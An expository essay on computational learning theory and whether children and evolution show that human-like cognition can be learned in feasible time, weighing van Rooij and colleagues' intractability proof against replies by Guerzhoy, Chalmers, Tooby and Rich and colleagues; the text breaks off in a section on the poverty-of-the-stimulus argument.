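# Human learners as evidence that cognition can be learned in feasible time

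## What it means for cognition to be feasibly learnable

Computational learning theory is the part of computer science that studies what a learner can work out from examples, and how much data and computing time it needs. Most of its theorems are about abstract objects such as logical formulas and circuits, but a few researchers have applied them to the human mind. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a mathematical proof to argue that no feasible procedure can learn human-like behaviour from records of what people do, even if the records are perfect and the engineer can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent.

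Children seem to be a counterexample to the proof. A newborn cannot speak or plan, but within a few years the child talks, guesses what other people are thinking and copes with situations that nobody prepared it for. It learns all this in a small number of waking hours, with a brain that uses very little power. Whether this contradicts the proof depends on the proof's technical definitions of "feasible" and "learn".

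### Tractable problems and hard ones

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial, meaning n raised to some fixed power. If every method needs more than that, the problem is intractable. A typical intractable growth rate is 2ⁿ, the number of ways to set n switches to on or off. The gap between n² and 2ⁿ is small at first and then enormous:

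| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps when a method takes 2ⁿ steps, since a machine a thousand times faster can only handle n = 60 in about the time the old one took for n = 50. Still, this definition of tractability is only a rough guide to practice. It counts a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as tractable, though such a method is too slow to use, and it excludes 2ⁿ methods that are practical when n is 20.

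Theorists usually cannot prove outright that a problem is intractable, so they prove a conditional result. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding an assignment of true or false to each of n variables that makes a given logical formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Theorists show that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which turns any instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an instance of the new one, so that a fast solver for the new problem would also solve the old one.

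Nobody has proved that problems like SAT lack efficient methods. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, and an article in Communications of the ACM marking the question's fiftieth anniversary describes a resolution as "far out of reach". A hardness proof therefore rests on an assumption. If the solver may use randomness, the usual assumption is that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised methods solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most computer scientists are confident that this assumption is true.

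NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. An efficient method must handle every instance of a problem, so one family of difficult instances is enough to make the problem hard, even if the rest are easy. SAT is NP-hard, but a simple method quickly solves 2-SAT, the special case in which each clause contains at most two variables. According to the same anniversary article, better algorithms and hardware have made many NP-complete problems, the hardest ones in NP, practical to solve. Learning algorithms also have worst cases. Each one fails on at least one distribution of data, according to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia. Theorists would often prefer to show that typical instances are hard, but they have mainly applied reductions to worst-case problems, according to a 2024 workshop report from the Banff International Research Station.

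### Two costs of learning

In the standard model of learning theory, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), a learner receives examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each example is an input with the label that an unknown rule gives it. The learner must output a rule that will probably be right about most new inputs from the same distribution. The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs, and the computational complexity is the number of steps it takes to turn them into such a rule.

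For a finite collection of candidate rules, a short formula gives a sufficient number of examples:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, H is the set of candidate rules, and |H| is the number of rules in it. ε is the error the learner will tolerate on new inputs, and δ is the tolerated chance that the procedure fails because the sample was unrepresentative. The formula assumes that H contains a correct rule.

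A bad rule is one that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it agrees with a single random example is less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees with all m is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Since the set contains at most |H| bad rules, the chance that any of them fits all the data is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

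Suppose that H holds every rule one can write down in exactly 1,000 bits, so that |H| = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and that ε and δ are both 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 693, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and m comes to roughly 70,000, which is small given that H contains more rules than there are atoms in the observable universe. Raising the confidence by cutting δ to one in a million adds fewer than a thousand examples. The length of the rule matters much more, because ln|H| grows in proportion to the number of bits. A rule of a billion bits would need about 70 billion examples at the same accuracy. A learner with a prior, meaning anything that makes it favour some rules before it sees data, can in effect start with a smaller H and so need fewer examples.

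This arithmetic guarantees that any rule in H that fits the 70,000 examples is probably a good one, but it doesn't limit the time needed to find such a rule. Trying the candidates one by one could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, a number with 302 digits. A faster method exists in some cases but, as far as anyone can tell, not in others.

### Parity, with and without noise

Parity rules illustrate both outcomes. Someone secretly picks a subset of the positions in a string of n bits. The string's label is 1 if the bits in those positions have an odd sum and 0 if the sum is even. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, so parity on 1,000 bits is the case worked above. Each wrong subset gives the wrong label on half of all inputs, so about 1,007 uniformly random examples are enough to identify the secret subset with 99 per cent confidence.

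Finding the secret subset is also easy. With three bits, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ each be 1 if the matching position is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The example 110 with label 1 means that a₁ + a₂ is odd, 011 with label 1 means that a₂ + a₃ is odd, and 111 with label 0 means that a₁ + a₂ + a₃ is even. Adding the equations for 110 and 111 gives a₃ = 1. Then a₂ = 0 and a₁ = 1, so the subset is the first and third positions. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For n bits it takes on the order of n³ steps, or about a billion for 1,000 bits, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

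If one label in ten is wrong at random, elimination becomes unreliable, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. A sum of twenty labels is correct only 50.6 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and a 1,000-bit problem needs sums of hundreds. The true subset still agrees with about 90 per cent of the labels and every other subset with about half, so some 9,000 random examples are enough to identify it. But nobody knows an efficient way to find it, and the known methods take a number of steps that grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) describes the difficulty of learning parity from randomly corrupted labels as "a well accepted hardness assumption", meaning that theorists build on it without having proved it.

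So a learner can have enough data to determine the answer but no feasible way to compute it. Using more data can sometimes reduce the computation needed. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) study whether a learner that must be fast needs more samples than it would with unlimited time, and they derive such trade-offs from NP-hardness. How the learner gets its examples also matters. According to *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* (2020), researchers know efficient methods for learning some classes of circuit when the learner chooses its own inputs, but none when it must use random samples.

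### The problem in the 2024 proof

The problem that van Rooij and colleagues analyse is a random-sample problem, and they name it AI-by-Learning. They picture an engineer who draws pairs (s, b) from a distribution D, where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of bits, and n is the maximum length of a situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and for each situation a smaller set Bₛ contains the behaviours that count as human-like. The engineer receives an integer K and a way of sampling from D. The task is to find a program, at most K bits long, for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the luck of the sampling,

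Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

In a randomly drawn situation, the program must be more likely than blind guessing to pick a human-like behaviour. Unlike in the sample bound, δ(n) here is the chance that the engineer succeeds, and ε(n) is the margin over guessing. Both need only be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. These are very weak requirements. Suppose n = 100, d = 3, and one of two possible behaviours is human-like. A program that is right 50.0001 per cent of the time would then pass, and the engineer would have to produce such a program in only one attempt out of a million.

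The limit K stands for the memory available to store the program. The engineer can buy more memory, but then faces the same problem with a larger K. The programs must come from a language that can express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines.

van Rooij and colleagues assume throughout that cognition is a form of computation, and they allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time. Their claim is therefore compatible with human thought being perfectly tractable from one moment to the next. What they hold to be infeasible is finding the program. An older dispute was about the running. In van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, the issue is whether a theory of the mind fails if it credits people with intractable calculations, or whether it is enough that people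 behave as if they had done them.

The proof of hardness uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample labelled strings and is promised that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than guessing. It must decide which is true. A fast learner for AI-by-Learning could solve this problem. One would set K to k, run the learner several times, and test whether its best program beats chance on fresh samples. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, no such learner can exist unless the standard assumption about NP is false.

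The NP-hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which builds the hard cases from noise-free parities. When a perfect program exists, it computes a parity of the input bits. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data; the NP-hard part is deciding whether a short program can compute such a rule. The construction splits each label into pieces and hides them in the input behind keys that a program has to store, so the shortest program stores the fewest keys that still recover the label. van Rooij and colleagues warn that scaling up would consume astronomical amounts of time and numbers of samples, but in these cases the obstacle is time, because a number of samples proportional to the program's size is enough.

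Hirahara's theorem depends on limiting the size of the learner's program. It still holds if the program may be somewhat longer than the shortest perfect one, but not if it may be any length that runs in polynomial time. When any such length is allowed, the evidence that learning is hard rests on cryptography and on assumptions about typical instances, and there are known obstacles to proving NP-hardness. More recent work still needs extra assumptions. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, use one from cryptography and another about the length of logical proofs.

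The distribution D matters just as much. The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds on every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that human behaviour is only one such distribution, and a highly structured one.

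## The case that human learners settle the question

Humans are evidence about that one distribution. In every generation, children acquire human cognition with brains that evolution produced. According to the existence argument, these two facts imply that some feasible process can learn human-like cognition, whatever may be true of learning in general. The argument has two versions, one about childhood and one about evolution.

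### Two versions of the argument

The childhood version has four premises:

1. Nearly all children come to think, speak and act in human-like ways, even in situations they have never met before.
2. They get much of this ability by learning. A child who grows up in another country speaks another language and knows different things.
3. Each child has only a few years, a limited amount of experience and one brain to learn with.
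4. A child's brain is a physical system, and a computer could reproduce its learning with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

If these premises are true, a feasible procedure for learning human-like cognition exists, because children carry one out. The fourth premise is the most theoretical, but van Rooij and colleagues can't easily reject it. They already assume that thinking is computation and runs in polynomial time, and the premise extends this assumption to learning.

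The evolutionary version starts further back:

1. Evolution produced the newborn's brain, starting from organisms that had no brain at all.
2. It did so through physical processes, without foresight or outside help.
3. It had about four billion years and whatever organisms were alive in that time.
4. Its success did not depend on an extraordinary stroke of luck.
5. A computer could reproduce the process with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

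The conclusion is that a feasible search can find a brain capable of learning human cognition, even if the search starts with nothing like one. In both versions, "feasible" means only that the process fitted into one childhood or the history of one planet.

The childhood version of the argument doesn't explain where the newborn's brain came from. If that brain already contains most of what cognition requires, the child learns only the rest, and an engineer who starts without such a brain might not be able to reproduce the result. Critics of AI also cite children's learning in support of their view. In a 2023 essay in the New York Times, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors contrast ChatGPT with a child who acquires language "speedily from minuscule data". Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, tentatively reads this as a claim that innate structure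 lets humans learn language, while language models cannot learn it to a human level.

The evolutionary version explains where the newborn's brain came from, but not how much a child has to learn. Evolution might have built nearly everything into the genome. Its search might also have required so much computation that no engineer could repeat it.

Together, the two versions of the argument cover the full development from no brain to an adult mind. A critic who credits the child's success to its inherited brain still has to explain how a blind physical process produced that brain. The two versions also show that the whole development needs no more resources than the Earth used. But they don't show that anyone can learn human behaviour from random samples of it, which is the task in AI-by-Learning.

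### Tooby and Chalmers

*The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) gives the shortest version of the idea. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, wrote it in answer to a question about machines that think, which the website Edge had put to its contributors, and he introduces himself as such a machine. He argues that machines with human-like thought must be possible, since they "have been overrunning the landscape" for thousands of years. This is hard to dispute if a human being counts as a machine, but it only establishes that such machines can exist. Tooby doubts that there is any general method for making them. In his view, a program that makes a system intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others, and evolution overcame this by combining many specialised programs.

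In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turns the evolutionary version into a formal argument. Its premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do this, people can produce artificial intelligence of at least human level "before long", meaning within centuries. Designers should be much faster than evolution because they have intelligence and forethought, which evolution lacked.

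Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had superintelligent help, needed an enormous amount of luck, or gone through a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He responds by rewriting the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who credits luck or divine help must openly reject that premise. This is a weaker answer to the objection about complexity, since a mechanical history can still be too long and intricate to repeat. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case that people will be able to build such a system, whereas the existence argument only requires that some feasible process can produce one.

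### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy connects the argument to complexity theory. His paper sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they claim, and he points out that the arguments from intractability and from unlearnability rely on assumptions such as P ≠ NP. He then asks whether a physicalist, someone who believes that only physical processes were at work on Earth, can take such an assumption for granted. The Earth produced organisms with human-level language. Suppose that producing such organisms is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then, according to Guerzhoy, one of two things must be true:

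- P = NP, or
- the emergence of such organisms was an exponentially unlikely event that happened on Earth anyway.

An event is exponentially unlikely if its probability shrinks exponentially with the number of parts that must come together. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates this with a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 from a junkyard, an image that creationists use against Darwin. This could happen, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of pieces. The possibility that intelligent life arose through an exponentially unlikely event is less absurd than it sounds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely that happens.

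Guerzhoy thinks doubt about P ≠ NP is clearly easier to accept than an exponentially unlikely event. He calls such doubt "merely somewhat uncommon", citing a 2019 poll, and concludes that sceptics who tacitly assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

But P = NP would not by itself explain what happened on Earth. Every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time method, but the polynomial could be enormous, and evolution might not use that method. As Aaronson notes, natural selection might need exponential time to produce something that another algorithm could produce quickly. Someone who chooses P = NP still has to explain how evolution came to use one of the fast methods.

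The dilemma also depends on an assumption about physics. Even if P ≠ NP, some natural process might solve NP-complete problems faster than any ordinary computer can. Aaronson proposes as a working principle that no physical process can solve these problems in polynomial time. Most sceptics and defenders would probably accept this, but it is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

### One case and a family of cases

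The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that P ≠ NP but the Earth needed no extraordinary luck because the particular problem it solved was easy. Intractability is a property of a family of problems of growing size, and a hard family, such as SAT, can have many easy members.

Subset sum, for example, is the task of finding numbers on a given list that add up to a given target, and the general problem is NP-hard. But in the list 2, 3, 7, 15, 31, each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, so a solver can work down from the top without guessing. If the target is 41, the answer must include 31, because the four smaller numbers add up to only 27. That leaves 10, so 15 is too big, and 7 must be included because 2 and 3 add up to only 5. That leaves 3, which is on the list, so the answer is 31 + 7 + 3.

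A list of 1,000 numbers with the same pattern has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, but solving it takes only about 1,000 such steps. A spectator who knew that subset sum is NP-hard and watched someone solve this list in a moment would be wrong to conclude that P = NP or that the solver had made an extremely lucky guess.

Guerzhoy draws this distinction in his 2024 reply to the proof. He compares the proof to claiming that a specific SAT formula is hard because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might be an instance of 2-SAT. He adds that nobody has shown that human behaviour is easy to learn either. Tooby makes a similar point about evolution, which never had to find methods for "the general class of all hypothetically possible computational problems".

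The human case is also a single case of fixed size, so it has no growth rate. To measure the complexity of a board game, theorists must first extend it to boards of every size. Aaronson reports that chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the number of moves, is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It provably has no polynomial-time method. But this result does not determine how hard it is to play well on the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

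Human beings have no obvious equivalent of the larger boards. The AI-by-Learning theorem concerns situations of ever greater length, but people have limited memories and lifespans. Aaronson raises the same difficulty about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He doubts that it makes sense to extend the test to arbitrarily long conversations, because human conversational capacity is finite.

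This also affects the second half of Guerzhoy's dilemma. If n is 20, one chance in 2ⁿ is about one in a million, so success would be unsurprising for a process that gets millions of attempts. If n is 1,000, success is practically impossible. Without a value for n, "exponentially unlikely" doesn't tell us how much luck would have been needed on Earth.

A finite case can still be impossibly difficult in practice. Suppose that two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before each is convinced that the other is conscious. Aaronson observes that a finite table could then list every possible conversation along with the next thing to say, and a program that looked up its replies there would pass the Turing test. But the table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe. Humanity is also a single finite case, so a theorem about growth can't settle how difficult its problem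 is, but that doesn't make the problem easy.

Because of the same gap, one success can't show that the growth rate is slow either. A single point fits a polynomial curve as well as an exponential one. To estimate how the resources needed to produce minds grow, one would need to measure the complexity of several minds and the resources each took to produce. In its final section, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* lists as an open question what it would mean for a finite number of observations to support or rule out a claim about growth.

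### The defender's reply

A defender of the existence argument can accept the third possibility without doubting that P ≠ NP. If the human case is easy, a proof that some other cases are hard does not rule out learning it, which is all the defender needs. If the human case is hard, it was still solved on Earth, and the sceptic has to explain how, perhaps by luck or by resources that no engineer could match.

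Guerzhoy makes the same kind of argument about a smaller task. He points out that the mathematics of the 2024 proof would be unchanged if human behaviour were replaced with the classification of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these images is intractable, although neural networks have learned to do it. He says the same of an even simpler task, telling bright images from dark ones. The ImageNet example leaves less room for doubt than the human one, because engineers know what data and computing power they used, and nobody suspects that they succeeded through extraordinary luck.

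The defender began by claiming that human learners show cognition to be feasibly learnable, but this reply supports only the weaker claim that the proof doesn't show the opposite. "Easy" can also mean easy for a particular learner. The subset-sum list is easy for a solver who works down from the largest number, but one who tried subsets at random would face 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The child may likewise have a method that makes cognition easy to learn, while the engineer lacks one.

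Aaronson mentions a more precise version of this worry, which the mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him. An efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist even if finding it takes exponential resources. If so, a computer could simulate a brain efficiently, but people might never be able to write the program. A working human brain shows only that an efficient program exists, so evidence against this possibility has to come from how evolution and childhood produced the program and what resources that took.

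In a 1972 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel predicted that a mathematical theorem would show it to be fantastically unlikely that the laws of physics alone could form a human body from randomly scattered particles "within geological time". Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists. He adds that complexity theorists are nowhere near being able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for the human brain to evolve.

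The dispute therefore depends on facts that a hardness proof can't establish. It matters how much a newborn's brain already contains, and how much language and other experience the child needs to complete it. If the brain contains little and the child needs little experience, the childhood version is strong evidence that cognition can be learned in feasible time. If the brain contains a great deal, the argument depends on evolution, and then it matters how many organisms selection acted on, what it can find with that many trials, and how often a planet like the Earth would produce speakers. It also matters whether children face the problem in the proofs. A learner in AI-by-Learning receives only random samples, whereas a child can experiment, ask questions and learn from people who want to teach it. If children depend on this help, their success is weak evidence about learning from random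 samples, however little data they use.

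## The reply that evolution only moves the difficulty

Several of the researchers behind the 2024 proof had already answered the evolutionary version of the argument, in a dispute about how people manage to act sensibly. They accept that evolution produced working minds, but they argue that saying "evolution did it" doesn't explain how evolution could succeed. They have proved theorems to show that the task is hard for evolution too.

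### Tractable minds that nobody can explain

van Rooij and colleagues do not doubt that people think with realistic resources. In 2008 van Rooij defended this idea as the tractable cognition thesis: since a brain has limited time and limited tissue, whatever it computes must be tractable. The 2024 proof allows for the thesis without requiring it. Cognitive scientists can use the thesis to test their theories. If a theory credits people with an intractable calculation, it needs revision, because the calculation must be feasible "by the cognitive system under study, *not* by scientists".

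The main text of the 2024 paper follows the engineer throughout. It doesn't describe how a child acquires a mind or how evolution produced one, and it mentions evolution only to cite earlier work on which kinds of mind could have evolved.

van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, restate the result for psychologists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is their term for a system that thinks at a human level in every domain, and they write of machine learning that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The theorem can't support a comparison like that, because NP-hardness gives no running time for a problem of any particular size. The article also makes a claim about people. According to van Rooij and Guest, no tractable account exists of how people reason, communicate, plan, draw analogies or form concepts. Human success is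 therefore something that they think science has yet to explain.

### From the mind to evolution

On the classical account, a rational person picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) starts from the known result that no polynomial-time method does this in every situation.

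A common response is that people use heuristics, quick methods that usually give good answers. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem solves a different problem from the one in the theory, because it must give wrong answers to some inputs. Its errors also can't be limited to a finite list of inputs. If they were, storing the right answers in a table and checking it first would turn the heuristic into a fast exact method, and no such method exists unless P = NP.

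A theorist can reply that the mind only ever solved the simpler problem. This is consistent, but then it is unclear why the answers to the simpler problem serve people so well. Rich and colleagues examine three theories that appeal to evolution at this point:

- **Resource-rationality.** Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people make the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the cost of computing it. Finding that trade-off is itself a hard problem, so they suggest that evolution has already found good methods for most decisions.
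- **The adaptive toolbox.** Gerd Gigerenzer and others propose that people rely on a set of very simple rules, such as betting on the tennis player they have heard of. Evolution supplied the rules and a simple way of choosing among them.
- **Massive modularity.** The mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each of which uses only a small part of the available information. Tooby, who thinks that evolution combined many specialised programs, helped to develop this theory.

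Each theory guarantees that the mind's own calculations stay cheap. But evolution must first find a mind of the right kind.

### The Architecture Adaptation problem

Rich and colleagues turn evolution's task into a formal problem, Architecture Adaptation. Its input consists of:

- a set S of situations, a set of representations and a set of actions
- a perception function p, where p(s) is the animal's representation of situation s
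- a function m that scores actions in a situation from 0 (worst) to 1 (best)
- a class of architectures, where each architecture C is a rule or set of rules for turning representations into actions, and has a cost
- a minimum value v, which must be above 0, and a cost limit d.

The task is to find an architecture C in the class that costs at most d and satisfies

(1/|S|) × Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v,

where the sum runs over all situations s in S. The animal's actions must be good enough on average, and the architecture must be cheap enough.

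Suppose an animal can notice whether an object is large and whether it moves. It should flee from large moving objects, eat small moving ones and ignore anything that keeps still. If its architecture uses only movement, the animal can eat whatever moves and ignore the rest, which is correct in three of the four situations and gives an average score of 0.75. If its architecture uses only size, it can't do better than 0.5. So if v is 0.7 and the animal can attend to just one feature, evolution has to find the architecture that uses movement. That is easy with two features, but if the animal can attend to ten features out of a hundred, there are about 17 trillion possible sets.

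The theories allow different classes of architectures. An adaptive toolbox must act quickly and use only a few bits of each representation. In a massively modular mind, each module ignores nearly all the information, but the modules together may use all of it. There must be fewer modules than situations, so that the mind isn't just a list of what to do in each situation. Resource-rational architectures vary in cost, whereas Rich and colleagues set the cost of the other kinds to zero. They also include classical minds, for which v is the highest value that the environment allows.

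### An exact cover puzzle

The hardness proofs use a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, a known NP-hard problem. The input is a set of elements, whose number is a multiple of three, and a list of triples of those elements. The question is whether one can pick triples from the list so that each element appears in exactly one of them. Take the numbers 1 to 6 and this list:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 6}, {3, 4, 6}

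A cover needs two triples with no number in common. Starting with {1, 2, 3} fails, because {4, 5, 6} is not on the list. But {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6} together contain each number once. If the third triple were {2, 4, 6} instead, there would be no cover, although every number would still appear on the list.

Checking every pair of triples is easy when there are six numbers. But with 300 numbers and 1,000 triples, there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to pick the 100 triples a cover needs, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list.

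Rich and colleagues show that one can quickly translate any puzzle of this kind into an environment, in such a way that a good enough architecture exists only if the puzzle has a cover. A fast way of adapting architectures to environments would therefore solve all the puzzles. They give a translation for each of the three theories. For classical minds they obtain the opposite result:

| Kind of mind | Running it | Evolving it |
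|---|---|---|
| Resource-rational | Tractable | NP-hard |
| Adaptive toolbox | Tractable | NP-hard |
| Massively modular | Tractable | NP-hard |
| Classically rational | Intractable | Tractable |

A classical mind is easy to evolve because a short program is enough. The program goes through every combination of actions and possible situations and takes the action with the highest value. It stays the same length however complicated the environment becomes.

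This result depends on how the model scores a classical animal. It counts the action the animal would eventually take but leaves out the time spent choosing, and a real animal that went through 2ⁿ combinations would starve before it acted. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that other obstacles might have kept classical minds from evolving. They mainly argue that a theorist who rejects the classical account because it is intractable does not avoid intractability by assuming that evolution solved an intractable problem instead.

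### Chance, modest goals and culture

Rich and colleagues hold that the limits on computation apply to evolution, even though it doesn't calculate or plan. Evolution works by random mutation, reproduction and selection, and they argue that a random search is still subject to those limits. They cite Leslie Valiant and Artem Kaznatcheev, who also apply such limits to evolution. This part of the argument assumes that NP is not contained in BPP.

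A random search can still succeed by luck. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, accept that humans might have evolved a toolbox through "truly extraordinary luck", which is one of the two options in Guerzhoy's dilemma. They add that appealing to evolution would then explain very little, since nobody would expect evolution to produce such a toolbox.

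Their 2019 theorems concern toolboxes made of short chains of simple cues, and also address several other possible ways around the difficulty. The problem is NP-hard for any fixed success rate above zero, even if evolution could settle for a toolbox that was good enough, as in what Herbert Simon called satisficing.

If an animal has ten possible actions and at least one of them works in each situation, then some action works in at least a tenth of the situations. An animal that always performs that action will reach a target of 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, a target of 1 per cent can be hard only if there are more than a hundred actions or many situations in which nothing works.

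Considering only environments that have a good toolbox doesn't help. Suppose a fast method always found a good toolbox in such environments. One could run it on any environment, stop it after the allotted time and check the result. The result would be a good toolbox if and only if the environment had one, so the method would also solve the original problem.

Gradual change doesn't remove the difficulty either. Rich and colleagues consider an animal that already has a good toolbox and must adapt it after a change in a single event, situation or action. If this were always easy, it would also be easy to build a toolbox for any environment, by starting with a tiny environment and adapting the toolbox as each piece is added. Since building a toolbox is hard in general, some of the small adjustments must be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use similar reasoning against engineers who hope to model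 the mind one capacity at a time, since the whole would be easy to make if the parts were easy to make and join.

Cultural evolution can involve foresight as well as chance, but Rich and colleagues argue that adding it to biological evolution does not remove the limit. The 2019 theorems also apply to individual learning, because they don't depend on how adaptation happens. If they undermine the existence argument, they undermine both its evolutionary and childhood versions.

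### The environment that evolution faced

All of these hardness results are about the worst case. They imply that no feasible process can find a good enough mind in every environment that allows one, but evolution only had to find one on Earth. The environments in the proofs encode difficult puzzles, and nobody has shown that the Earth's environment does. Guerzhoy objected to the 2024 proof on the grounds that human behaviour is one highly structured distribution, and a similar objection applies here because the Earth is one highly structured environment.

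The number of possible minds doesn't determine how hard it is to search through them. Rich and colleagues count about 2.9 × 10¹⁹⁸ possible toolboxes for an environment with ten actions and 100 events that an animal might notice. But they also point out that some exponentially large search spaces are easy to search. The 2ⁿ subsets in noise-free parity are one example.

The theorem about gradual change has the same limitation. It implies that some series of small changes leads to a hard adjustment, but such a series need not have occurred in the history of life. A lineage that faced a hard adjustment could have died out while others survived in places where the changes were easier to follow. Humans could therefore have evolved in one environment even if evolution failed in most others.

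In *Ignorance is bliss*, Wareham, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) proved that adapting even a simple architecture that reacts to its surroundings is NP-hard "unless very special conditions apply", whether the adapting is done by engineering, development, evolution or learning.

Rich and colleagues could answer that "the environment was easy" explains no more than "evolution did it". This is a fair complaint about explanation, since nobody has identified the features of the Earth that made the search feasible, or proved that any realistic set of features would. But the existence argument requires only that evolution succeeded without extraordinary luck, not an account of how it succeeded. The theorems give a reason to doubt this only if the Earth's environment was one of the hard ones.

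### A friendly world

Rich and colleagues end their 2020 paper by doubting that evolution made all of cognition tractable by design, because this leaves too much for evolution to do. They find it more plausible that evolution did part of the work and prepared minds to put together their own ways of choosing. But the 2019 theorems also cover learning, so dividing the work between evolution and childhood doesn't make it tractable in the worst case. Something about the actual world has to help. Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that the world must be "friendly", perhaps to evolution as well as to cognition, in that it tends to present solvable tasks. They say that this is not yet an explanation.

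Simple rules can work well in an environment and still be hard for evolution to find. Where famous tennis players usually win, betting on the famous player is a good rule, but it may be hard to discover which of many simple rules are good. The theorem about environments that have a good toolbox makes this precise. Rich and colleagues conclude that the conditions under which simple rules succeed differ from those under which a feasible process can find them.

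If the world is friendly in both ways, the evolutionary version of the existence argument mostly holds. Evolution would be a feasible process that found a working mind because the case on Earth was easy. Guerzhoy's dilemma leaves out this possibility. Rich and colleagues would then be conceding that such a process exists, while insisting that nobody understands it.

The suggestion also makes it harder to apply the 2024 proof to human behaviour. The world people live in shapes what they do. If that world is easy enough for evolution and children to learn from, records of human behaviour may also be easier to learn from than the distributions in the proof, some of which use keys to hide the answer. van Rooij and colleagues would need a separate argument that the records are not easier, because their theorem is a worst-case result.

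Such an argument might rest on the difference between the two tasks. Evolution selected organisms by how they fared in the world, and they didn't have to match anyone's existing behaviour. The engineer in AI-by-Learning has to match human behaviour and sees only samples of it. The world's structure could help creatures that act in it, while a record of their actions remained hard to learn from. Part of that help may also depend on the fit between the world and the brain a child is born with, and an engineer who starts without that brain wouldn't get it.

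## The reply that children begin with much of the answer

Nativists think that evolution has put the decisive part of human cognition into the newborn's brain, and that experience only completes it. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) recounts Chomsky's 1980 argument that acquiring a language is like growing a heart or a lung, which develops along lines laid down in the genome. Hearts grow quickly and reliably, but not by learning. If language is similar, the speed at which children acquire it shows little about what a learner could do without the same inheritance.

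### Two rules for asking a question

The main nativist argument, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, is that children hear too little to explain what they come to know. The standard example concerns questions in English. To turn "The child is hungry" into "Is the child hungry?", a speaker moves "is" to the front. A rule that moves the first "is" in the sentence would produce this question, and so would a rule that moves the "is" of the main clause.

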